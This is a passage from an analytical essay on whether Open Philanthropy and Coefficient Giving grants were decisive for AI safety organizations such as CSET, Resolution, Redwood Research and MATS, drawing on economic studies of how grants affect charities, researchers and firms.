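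Soskis also asks whether a similar think tank would have appeared if Scott hadn't decided to start one. A former researcher at the Overseas Development Council wondered whether Scott might have revived the council under Birdsall if its donors had waited a little longer. Fred Bergsten, who had helped the council look for a new leader and later co-founded CGD, thought the council had already deteriorated too far. Birdsall had suggested placing the new group inside the Carnegie Endowment, where she worked, and Bergsten had considered housing it in his own institute. CGD's existence as an independent organization therefore seems to have depended on Scott's money, though some of its research might have happened elsewhere.

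Payment records alone would give a misleading picture of how much Scott's pledge mattered. Scott sent $5 million of it to Bergsten's institute, which gave the new think tank office space for its first six months. He planned to pay the other $20 million in quarterly installments over five years, but he and Birdsall slowed the payments as other donors arrived, and about $3.5 million was still unpaid in December 2015. Birdsall thought the outstanding promise helped her raise money whether or not the money had arrived, an effect that a calculation of Scott's share of the funding would miss.

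This is better evidence than a speech at a celebration, because Soskis compared several people's accounts and looked for alternatives. It still relies heavily on what participants remembered more than a decade later. Open Philanthropy was also not a neutral client. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Karnofsky 2016) discloses that Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $3 million earlier that year. Open Philanthropy says it learned from its histories that a surprisingly large number of successful nonprofits began with a funder's initiative. But Soskis started with projects already known for their claims to high impact, so his cases can't show how often funders start organizations that fail. The Wolfensohn Center for Development, which opened at the Brookings Institution in 2005 with a similar mission, closed after five years.

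### When the money stops

The Overseas Development Council lost its main philanthropic donor, the Ford Foundation, in the late 1990s. It looked for other funding, didn't find enough, and closed. This is more direct evidence that Ford's grants made the difference than anyone's opinion about what would have happened without them.

But donors often leave groups that are already in trouble. Former staff and other observers told Soskis that the council had been slow to move beyond foreign aid, had concentrated on academic research when foundations wanted advocacy, and had become too afraid of losing donors to do critical work. Politicians had also lost interest in development after the Cold War. Ford's money may have kept the council open, but the problems that drove Ford away probably discouraged other donors too. A healthier group might have replaced the grant.

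When a group survives the loss of its main donor, that donor's earlier grants can seem less important than they were. A group that loses its main donor in its tenth year and carries on no longer needs that donor, but it may have found new ones only because ten years of grants had paid for the work that made its reputation.

The best evidence comes from cases where a donor disappears for reasons unrelated to its grantees. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022 because of its own finances. Groups that lost grants that month lost them for reasons other than weak work, so what happened to them better shows how easily the field could replace a donor.

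### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Comparing all funded groups with all refused ones would exaggerate what grants do, since a competent funder picks groups that would have done better anyway. Economists try to avoid this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Because these applicants were almost equally good, the results of those who missed out show roughly how the winners would have done without the money.

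Andreoni and colleagues studied 5,071 applications to a British program that gave charities £60,000 or more from National Lottery proceeds between 2002 and 2005. Assessors scored each proposal, but committees didn't have to follow the scores and often funded lower-scoring proposals over higher-scoring ones. The researchers compared each charity's income before and after the decision. They then repeated the analysis on applications with scores in the range where either decision was possible, since matters such as regional balance, rather than quality, were more likely to have decided those outcomes.

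In small charities, with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, a grant raised total income by about 50 percent on average over the following years. The increase was about 20 percent in charities with incomes up to £1 million, and the study found no clear effect in larger ones. Over five years, each pound granted to a small charity added about a pound to its income, so the refused charities had not found the money elsewhere. In medium-sized charities, each pound added £1.64, so grants may have attracted other donors, but this result was much less certain when the comparison included only close decisions. Charities that won grants were also less likely to stop filing accounts, a rough sign of closure, though the study describes this evidence as suggestive.

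Earlier research on government grants in the United States and Canada had found nearly the opposite. An extra dollar of public money reduced donations by 80 cents to a dollar, mainly because charities cut back their own fundraising. In AI safety, a founder with a large Open Philanthropy grant may similarly have stopped looking for other donors. In that case, the grant would have caused the lack of other donors in the accounts.

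Medical researchers seem to have more alternative sources of funding than small charities do. In a 2011 paper, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers' scores largely determine who gets these grants, so Jacob and Lefgren could compare researchers on either side of the funding line. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggested that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the study greatly understates what research money achieves, but its estimate of what the NIH added may be about right.

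Publications may also be too narrow a measure. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* statistically matches successful and unsuccessful British applicants. It finds no significant effect of an early award on publications or citations, but winners had considerably more research income afterward. A grant can therefore help someone stay in a field and attract later donors without an obvious change in output.

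The economist Sabrina Howell studied new companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. The department gives small firms a first grant of up to $150,000, and winners can apply for a second of up to $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will get money. On average, 11 firms apply and fewer than two win. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) describes data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

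*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) found that the first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), adds that the effects were stronger for firms that were shorter of money, and suggests that investors were probably not just treating the award as a mark of quality. The size of the effect on patents is less settled. Howell's 2019 report puts the increase in patents, weighted by citations, at about 250 percent, while the National Academies summarize her 2017 article as finding at least 30 percent.

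The larger second grant achieved much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports Howell's conclusion that it had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for it, and she found signs that these were the stronger firms. If AI safety groups resemble these firms, a first grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could matter more to a group's existence than later grants of millions.

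The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion about whether a grant made a difference. Howell's slides for the National Academies describe a 2000 study by Scott Wallsten, who compared 367 winners of the same kind of federal grant with 90 rejected firms. He found no effect on employment and concluded that the grants had displaced the firms' own research spending. Howell's design is more persuasive because it compares firms ranked next to each other in the same competition.

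### Why these results may not carry over to AI safety

Replacement funding was common in one of these three settings and apparently rare in the other two, so there is no general rate to apply to AI safety. A safety group in 2018 probably had fewer alternative funders than a medical researcher, which would make losing a grant more serious. But the few donors it could ask tended to know one another. One of them might fund a good group because Open Philanthropy had refused it, or might take the refusal as a warning and stay away. In either case, the group's later history would partly reflect how other donors reacted to the refusal, so it would not show what happens when a grant is simply missing.

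Groups in a small field also affect each other. If a funded lab hires the founder of a refused one, the refused lab closes partly because the other lab got the grant. Comparing the two labs then overstates what the grant added to the field. By contrast, a lottery grant to a village advice center is unlikely to have much effect on an applicant in another county.

Such a study can cover only close decisions, and Open Philanthropy's most important grants may never have been close. In active grantmaking, there is often no competing application to compare with. The funder also existed for every applicant in these studies, successful or not, so even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of losing one grant, rather than the effect of the funder never existing.

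A study of individual AI safety grants might still be possible, but it would need the names of refused applicants and some record of how close they came to being funded, and the funder publishes neither. Refusals made before the final approval stage would be more useful to study, since almost every grant that reaches that stage goes through. The former grantmaker who wrote about unpublished successes also reports that the governance team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that may well have deserved funding, mostly because it had too few staff to assess them. It would be worth knowing what happened to those applicants, because the decisions had less to do with the quality of their work.

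## Organizations created with the funder's money: CSET and Resolution

Whether a group would have opened without its funder often depends on what counts as the same group. A think tank with five researchers could have had the same name, director and address as one with fifty, so it helps to ask what, if anything, would have opened instead.

The funder has supported two organizations almost from their first day, but they differ in whether they exist because of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019. Resolution, which launched in June 2026, is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

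### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the January 2019 grant that launched CSET, $55 million over five years. The funder expected governments to face more demands to act as AI improved. It thought large spending decisions or new regulations could do great good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. It wanted officials to have good advisers by the time they made those decisions.

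Open Philanthropy also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials concentrated too much on technological superiority. It had paid for outreach about his report *Technology Roulette*, which argued that having better technology than its rivals does not make a country safe, because it doesn't prevent accidents or the unexpected results of many systems interacting. Danzig counted the First World War among such results. Open Philanthropy feared that the same attitude toward AI could lead to an arms race, or to a first strike by a country that expected to lose its weapons if it waited.

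Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give officials useful advice, because nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well. Another concern was that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, which Open Philanthropy thought could be harmful.

Open Philanthropy also worried about losing Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Earlier he had worked in global health. Open Philanthropy's staff asked people in defense, intelligence and policymaking about him in confidence, and came to believe he was respected in those fields. They thought he combined government experience with concern about technological risk "to a unique degree," and warned that they would have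 to reconsider their support if he left. CSET's founding may therefore have depended on Matheny as much as on the money, since Open Philanthropy might well not have given its $55 million if he had taken another government job that winter.

### Whose idea it was

It is less clear who first proposed the think tank. In CSET's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Dewey Murdick, who joined as director of data science and later ran CSET, dates the early planning sessions to 2018. Open Philanthropy credits Matheny with assembling the founding team. But Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes CSET as "incubated" by the 2019 support, which could mean anything from proposing the organization to paying its first salaries.

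Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy. Between the two jobs, she studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. According to a wiki, *Timeline of Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, she helped shape the plan for CSET while she still worked for the funder, but this is weak evidence, and Open Philanthropy's account of the grant mentions only her earlier job. The idea most likely took shape among a few people who already knew one another, some of them close to the funder.

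If Open Philanthropy had refused only this grant, those people would still have had a plan and a respected leader to take to other donors. But if it had never worked on AI, Toner's career would have gone differently, and the plan might not have existed.

### Who else might have paid

Without CSET, officials could still have found people to brief them on AI, because Washington already had think tanks that wrote about technology and war. The Center for a New American Security had published Danzig's report, and larger institutions such as Brookings also worked on national security. CSET may still have been the city's first think tank "focused entirely on security and emerging technology," as Toner describes it in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

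Without Open Philanthropy's funding, CSET's analysts would probably have had less data. CSET employs data scientists and linguists alongside its policy analysts. Its review of its first five years (CSET, 2023) reports that by the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, and made 192 of them public. It built free tools for tracking scientific research and the chip supply chain, and it makes research grants, including to the safety group FAR.AI. A think tank funded by separate project grants would find it hard to keep a translation service running for questions that have not yet come up. Murdick similarly said, when thanking his funders in 2021, that their model let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

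The other early donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million in 2019 for a project on AI and cybersecurity and $3 million more in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) — Grant Received* (2026). Its first gift was less than 4 percent of Open Philanthropy's. The Musk Foundation gave between $1 million and $6 million in CSET's first five years. Someone with Matheny's reputation could probably have raised that much without Open Philanthropy, and it could have supported a handful of researchers at Georgetown or inside an existing think tank.

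The most plausible large replacement funder was Eric Schmidt, the billionaire former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI while Matheny was a member. In October 2021, nearly three years after CSET began, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington nonprofit that works on AI and American competitiveness, roughly CSET's subject. By then his work on the commission had given him a staff and a program. If Schmidt would eventually have backed Matheny, Open Philanthropy's grant let CSET start two or three years earlier, and CSET did its main early work on chips in those years.

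On this evidence, some kind of program led by Matheny could well have started without Open Philanthropy, but it almost certainly couldn't have grown into a think tank with more than fifty full-time staff by its third year.

### From $55 million to over $100 million

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, both as general support. With the original grant, the total is $101.92 million. When CSET announced the last increase, it put the amount at $42 million and the total for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The two organizations may have been counting different agreements, since CSET was describing what the funder had signed with the university.

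Matheny left CSET for the White House staff in March 2021, and Murdick succeeded him. Open Philanthropy had said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but five months later it committed nearly $39 million more. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation of CSET's work. CSET had published over 120 reports by then, so the 2021 grants expanded an established organization.

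Open Philanthropy's $101.92 million made up an estimated 82 to 95 percent of donations to CSET, based on CSET's 2023 donor list, which places each donor in a range. The lower figure assumes that the other donors gave the most their ranges allow, about $22 million in total, and the higher figure assumes that they gave the least.

The Hoya reported that the 2021 money would sustain CSET through 2025. CSET planned to diversify its funding in 2024, and at the end of that year CSET (2024) asked readers for donations. Its largest donors in 2025 were Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, which each gave at least $1 million. Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Companies including Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures is among the 2025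 donors, but Open Philanthropy is still the only donor above $10 million in the cumulative list in CSET's *Funding Policy*.

These new donors probably haven't fully replaced Open Philanthropy's funding, which averaged about $14.6 million a year over the seven years its commitments were meant to cover. To match that in 2025, Falls and Google.org would have had to give more than $10 million between them, and each has given less than $10 million in total, according to the cumulative list. CSET may also have been spending what remained of the 2021 grant. It is still open, with Toner as interim executive director since September 2025, but 2026 is a harder test of its funding, and it has not yet published its donors for that year.

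### CSET and the chip export controls

CSET's best-known claim to influence concerns the US Commerce Department's rules of October 7, 2022, which restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train leading AI models, and only a few companies, most of them in the United States and allied countries, can make the chips or the machines. The rules were the most ambitious attempt so far to govern AI through its hardware, an approach that other groups also research.

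The case for CSET's influence starts with a paper it published in 2020, which explained why AI developers who have to use older or general-purpose chips face far higher costs. In January 2021 it published a study of the chip supply chain that showed which steps China could not yet carry out itself. CSET says that its staff then built relationships with officials and members of Congress, and that its work helped inform thinking "across multiple administrations" about how to control China's access to chipmaking equipment.

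By 2021, former CSET staff were also working at the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to CSET. Matheny held a post in both. Tarun Chhabra, formerly a senior fellow at CSET, became the council's senior director for technology in January 2021, and Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's early research on chips, later joined the council's staff. So several people who knew this research well worked close to the officials planning the controls.

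CSET claims less influence than this history might suggest. It says it influenced the debate about manufacturing equipment, but it doesn't claim to have proposed the restriction on chips. It says only that the Biden administration "then moved" to control them, after which CSET turned to whether China could rent the same chips through cloud services. There is reason to discount even these claims, because they come from an annual report in which CSET thanks its donors and seeks new ones.

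The controls also had other causes. Before CSET published its 2020 paper, American officials had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2020, the Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and that December it restricted China's largest chipmaker. Chip shortages during the pandemic then made semiconductors a political issue in their own right. The American government was already restricting China's access to chip technology, so it might have adopted something like the 2022 rules without CSET's help.

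The National Security Commission on AI is another possible cause, because it recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021. Some of its influence may have been CSET's, since Matheny was one of its commissioners and its reports cited CSET research. Crediting CSET with the staff moves, by contrast, could overstate its influence. Chhabra had worked in the Obama White House and at Brookings, and Matheny had run an intelligence agency, so the Biden administration would probably have hired both if CSET had never existed. CSET may have given them a better knowledge of chips and a set of colleagues to call, which is a smaller contribution than putting them in office.

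Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rules, gave the keynote at a CSET symposium in April 2025 and joined CSET's advisory board that October, both after leaving office. This shows that he thinks well of CSET, but not that its research changed what he did in 2022. Better evidence would be drafts of the rules that used CSET's analysis, or testimony from officials who had initially favored a different design.

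CSET most likely affected the design and timing of the chip export rules. Officials had to decide which machines mattered and which allies made them, and CSET had spent two years gathering that information. Without CSET, the United States would probably still have restricted China's access to advanced chips. Open Philanthropy deserves even less credit than CSET, since a smaller program under Matheny, with only a few researchers, might also have made chips its top priority.

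Even if CSET helped bring about the controls, it is debatable whether its funder wanted them. Open Philanthropy had hoped to make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. Three weeks before the rules came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that a larger lead gives American developers time to be careful. But a country can also use its lead to go faster, and Danzig argued that being ahead does not prevent accidents.

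CSET's research supported more than one policy direction. It surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that skilled people were the main resource for progress. It presented this as a challenge to the popular view that AI advances mainly through more computing power. If that is right, controls on chips matter less. Open Philanthropy paid for general analysis, so it had limited say over which findings officials took up.

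### Resolution's plan and its grant

Seven years after CSET, Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant to a new organization, Resolution. By September 2026 it had approved $160 million, which it calls its largest AI safety grant ever. Of that, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. It confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

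Geoffrey Irving leads the organization. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His co-founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an existing research nonprofit. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on AI. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

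They want better reasons to trust an AI system than good behavior in tests, because a released system may face situations that nobody could test beforehand. The Timaeus researchers study how neural networks learn using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how the solutions available to a network shape what it learns. Irving is known for work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage. Researchers would like to prove that, under stated assumptions, training a system this way makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare, given enough training and data.

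The founders think each approach needs the other. A proof that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate would be of little use if training never led the systems to that strategy, and a theory of learning could show whether it will. The founders also want AI models to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. This requires a lot of computing power, which helps explain why the grant is so large for a group of this size.

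### Founding or scaling?

Resolution's founders announced their plan, under the earlier name Sequent, before they announced the grant. They already had a team, a research program and a target of $100 million to $150 million for their first fundraising round. This makes Resolution different from an organization that the funder thought of and then found someone to run. But the order of the announcements doesn't prove that the founders would have gone ahead without Coefficient Giving, because talks with a funder can begin before anything is public.

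Much of the research would have continued without Coefficient Giving's grant. Timaeus already existed. The UK institute's alignment team was running a £30 million program of research grants, and Irving could have stayed there. The merger probably did depend on the grant, at least on this scale, with everyone in one organization and enough money for computing. The grant is therefore mostly a case of scaling for the research and closer to founding for the organization, although a smaller Resolution might have opened with other donations.

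Few donors could have offered $108 million in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation could have, but Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if they found that alignment was going badly, and taking most of their first budget from OpenAI's parent foundation might have made that harder. The founders also hoped that Anthropic's shareholders would become large donors after the company went public, but it didn't file to do so until October. They could have waited for that money, but they expect that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, so a year's delay would have used up a large part of the time they think they have.

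Resolution also takes people away from similar work elsewhere. Its founders acknowledge that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage for other new groups. Some of its staff come from the UK government's institute, one of the institutes Berger described as struggling to keep people. Resolution may still be worthwhile if researchers do much better work together than apart, as its founders expect, but it is too early to tell.

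### How the funder looks for founders

In both cases, somebody outside the funder was ready to lead before the grant. In active grantmaking, the funder starts before it has found a leader. Staff study an area, such as the security of AI models, and work out what is missing. In spring 2026 their list of gaps included a credible scorecard comparing AI companies, better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, and more specialized outside auditors. They then outline a project to fill a gap and look for someone to lead it, often someone with a good job who has not applied for anything. If that person agrees, the staff help get the project running quickly, and a first grant pays for it.

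One of the funder's AI teams closed an open call for proposals to free staff time for this. People who might have applied lost that chance, and some may have had good ideas that were not on the funder's list.

The staff could instead spend that time giving more money to established groups, several of which say they could use it. The funder's reasons for holding back are that some groups don't want to rely on it more heavily, that extra money may do less good at established groups than in a new project, and that its staff can't reassess every grantee every few months. These reasons are reasonable, but they come from the people who make the decisions, and outsiders can't compare the projects that resulted with the grants that weren't made.

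Organizations started through active grantmaking should be more likely than other grantees to owe their existence to the funder. Donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly choose among applications, so they can't fund a project that nobody has proposed. But Coefficient Giving especially seeks recruits from the leading AI companies, and some of those recruits may leave valuable safety work there.

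In September 2026 the funder made this search public with Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, where authorities certify aircraft and investigators study crashes, and argues that nobody is yet responsible for many of the equivalent jobs in AI. The project uses talent scouts, pays a bounty to people who refer a successful founder, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also has a page of suggested initiatives, so a determined founder can start without their own idea. If such a founder succeeds, it will be fairly easy to argue that the organization exists because of the funder, but harder to say what the founder would have built otherwise.

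### An institute for mathematicians

A founder's plans can change quickly, as they did for Jacob Tsimerman, who received a $10 million grant. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. At the end of that month he was about to join OpenAI, and Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reported Tsimerman's view that the best place to work on AI safety was inside a company that builds the models. In early September he announced that he was co-founding the independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

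The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). It will run seminars and working groups like a university department, but will publish some results as blog posts or lecture notes to avoid the delays of peer review. Tsimerman, its scientific director, told Be Giant that mathematicians are comfortable with problems that nobody yet has the right ideas for (*Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

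Coefficient Giving cites this grant as an example of a fast decision but does not say who approached whom, so it may not be a case of active grantmaking. Tsimerman was already working in AI safety before the grant, having co-written a paper in 2025 on ways that AI could lead to human extinction and taken leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. The grant's main effect is more likely to be on the visiting professors, most of whom would presumably have stayed with their usual research without it.

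Other institutions were also putting money into mathematics and AI. Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* offers two-year fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with a research nonprofit. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, a broader purpose that need not include safety. A new Fields medalist with a plan would have had a good chance of interesting one of these donors or another within a year, but he would have been much less likely to have the money in time for the institute's first full research semester, which begins in January 2027.

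## Organizations that grew on its grants: Redwood Research and MATS

Redwood Research, a Berkeley safety lab, and MATS, a training program, depended on Open Philanthropy for their scale. Other people started them and could have kept some version of them going, but Open Philanthropy's money made them much bigger. In 2024 Redwood spent less than a quarter of what it had spent the year before, so its history gives some idea of what the lab could do on a small budget.

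### Redwood's donors

Redwood, which works on controlling untrusted AI systems, opened in 2021 under Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and William Zito. That year Open Philanthropy made it four general support grants totaling $9.42 million. It committed another $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and granted $5.3 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave Redwood $1.274 million, also for general support.

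The table compares these grants with the totals in Redwood's tax filings, which are available in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | SFF | All donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million | none known | $13.9 million | $2.3 million |
| 2022 | $10.7 million | $1.27 million | $11.97 million | $12.8 million |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | none known | $9.4 million | $12.6 million |
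| 2024 | none known | none known | $9,659 | $2.9 million |
| 2026 | over $70 million for two years | none known | no filing yet | no filing yet |

Redwood reported $11,974,000 in donations in 2022, exactly the sum of the two known grants, so those were almost certainly its only gifts that year. In 2021 and 2023 it received about $8.6 million more than the known grants, from donors not named in the public filings. Open Philanthropy's known grants made up 72 percent of donations over the four years to 2024. If all the unexplained money also came from Open Philanthropy or the couple behind it, the share would be 96 percent.

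Whether Redwood needed Open Philanthropy to open depends partly on who gave the nearly $4.5 million in unexplained gifts it received in 2021, almost twice what it spent that year. If the donors were independent and weren't giving because Open Philanthropy had, the lab could have started without Open Philanthropy. The three founders already had a plan and some supporters. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had proposed one of the first projects and sat on the board. A small Redwood would therefore have had a fair chance of opening anyway, though the evidence is thin.

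### A year with $22,060 in revenue

Redwood's revenue fell from $10.04 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, but it still had net assets of $6.5 million at the end of 2024. A charity may record a multi-year grant as revenue long before spending it. Redwood started 2024 with net assets of $8.3 million and spent $2.9 million that year. Income and spending alone would have left $5.4 million, so some other adjustment must have added about $1.1 million.

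Redwood therefore paid its 2024 expenses out of savings. Most of the money it had ever received came from Open Philanthropy, so those earlier grants helped fund Redwood that year even without a new one.

Redwood's spending fell by $9.7 million between 2023 and 2024, partly because it had stopped running a large office. In its early years it operated Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley that also housed staff from other safety groups. Its 2022 filing lists 38 employees and $2.07 million in occupancy costs, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Constellation later became a separate organization. In 2023 a related organization was already paying part of the salaries of several Redwood officers, including the former head of the office.

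The research team shrank too. Four of the best-paid technical staff left between June and November 2023. Redwood's reported payroll for 2024 was about $742,000, and nearly all of it went to three people: Shlegeris, who had become chief executive; Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist; and a researcher who left in July. Others may also have worked there, since the other $2.2 million of spending could include contractors. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt mention another researcher who was for a time the only person working full-time on one of their projects.

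Redwood has no public filing yet for 2025. At its 2024 spending rate, its remaining $6.5 million would have lasted into 2027, so it may not have needed a large gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list Redwood as a recipient. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

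### The 2023 critique

In spring 2023 a group of pseudonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They counted just over $21 million in funding, about a third of it for Constellation. The FTX Future Fund had promised a further $6.6 million that never arrived. The critics argued that Open Philanthropy had given almost $10 million to a group whose founders had good reputations but little or no track record. They said the only other nonprofit safety lab to have received as much from Open Philanthropy was OpenAI, in 2017.

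The critics thought Redwood had produced some useful research but too little for the money. It had grown to about 15 researchers, few of them senior in machine learning, and then lost around ten people through layoffs and departures. It had dropped its main line of research twice. The critics believed more experienced researchers could have found the problems with those projects before Redwood hired people to work on them. Former staff and others had told the critics about burnout and sudden dismissals.

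They were also concerned about Redwood's ties to its funder. Some Redwood leaders had close personal relationships with Open Philanthropy grantmakers, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked from Constellation, an arrangement for which Open Philanthropy paid Redwood. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board. The tax filings show that he stayed until November 2023, and that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, was a director until August 2024.

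These ties could have made Open Philanthropy too generous. They may also have put off other donors. Open Philanthropy could learn about unpublished research in person, so Redwood had less reason to write it up, and a foundation in another city would have had little to judge the lab by. In that case, Open Philanthropy's large share of the funding would partly result from its closeness to Redwood, and would be weaker evidence of whether anyone else would have funded the lab.

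Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, accepted much of the criticism. He said trying to grow too quickly had been the lab's most important mistake so far, and that Karnofsky and Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. So Open Philanthropy made it possible for Redwood to have 38 employees, but it didn't insist on that size. Thomas disagreed with the critics about the research. He said the team had studied earlier work before starting its most criticized project, and that the critics had underrated that project's best result.

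Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought the critics' standard would make almost any ambitious research program look bad in its early years. He blamed Redwood for being slow to notice that its methods were failing, but not for choosing a hard problem. The critics also judged that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of a Berkeley research center without 3.5 times the output. But they acknowledged that the two had about as many people working on the most extreme risks, which weakens the comparison.

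The critics and their readers also argued about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. One researcher doubted that other labs would have received it, since Open Philanthropy had more money than it could find good uses for. Steinhardt replied that grantmakers' time was scarce and that Redwood had taken up a lot of it. He had sent Open Philanthropy a list of academics he thought it should fund. One of its grantmakers confirmed that she had been slow to contact them, mainly because she was busy with applications from groups that had lost FTX money. Time spent on Redwood could therefore have delayed other grants even if Open Philanthropy had enough money for them.

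### What the lean years show

Redwood did much of its best-known work with very few people. In 2023, Cotra used the last 20 minutes of a meeting to ask Shlegeris and Greenblatt what they would do if they had to make AI systems safe immediately. That discussion grew into the research Redwood is now best known for. They say the first major project took an average of two or three people about four months. Greenblatt later got most of the core results of another influential project in about six weeks of focused work, although finishing the paper took much longer.

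The earlier expansion may have been necessary. Greenblatt was not a founder but was on the technical staff by 2022, when Redwood was hiring quickly, and a lab of four or five people might never have recruited him. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also say their disappointments with the research Redwood abandoned made them compare complicated methods with simple ones earlier and think harder about which problems mattered.

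A follow-up to the 2023 project took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the original, and Shlegeris partly blames the small number of people working on it. Fellows from MATS helped for a while. Redwood's budget understates what its research cost during the lean years, because another organization with the same main funder was paying some of the researchers.

Cotra's question influenced the research in a way that no grant record would show. It probably led to the research happening sooner rather than making it possible, because Shlegeris had been giving talks on nearly the same question for years. Someone else might have prompted the same conversation a few months later.

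Redwood could plausibly have survived without Open Philanthropy after 2023 if it had spent about $3 million a year, since the unexplained gifts of 2021 and 2023 would have covered almost three years at that rate. But by then it had used Open Philanthropy's grants to build its reputation, its senior research staff and several million dollars in savings. There is better evidence that the lab's size depended on Open Philanthropy. When the large grants stopped, nobody replaced them, and the lab stayed small until Coefficient Giving offered more.

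The 2026 grant is the clearest case of scaling. It provides at least $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024 and nearly three times its spending in 2022, when it was also running Constellation. Coefficient Giving cites the grant as an example of its grantmakers encouraging a grantee to propose bigger plans. It generally urges strong grantees to budget more for computing power and to pay enough to compete for the best people. Shlegeris and Greenblatt now have results to build on, but Redwood still has to grow far faster than it did in 2021 and 2022, when its leaders found it hard to manage the people they hired.

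### From five fellows to more than a hundred

MATS started as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Berger, the funder's chief executive, has written that its first grant to the students was $250,000 in 2019, and that the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS dates its first program to the winter of 2021–22, about two years after the grant, so the money may have paid mostly for groundwork or for the students' other activities.

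MATS's fifth program, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. By summer 2026 about 2,200 people were applying, and MATS made around 120 offers. The mentors, some of whom work for AI companies, volunteer their time, so donations mainly pay for stipends, housing, offices and staff.

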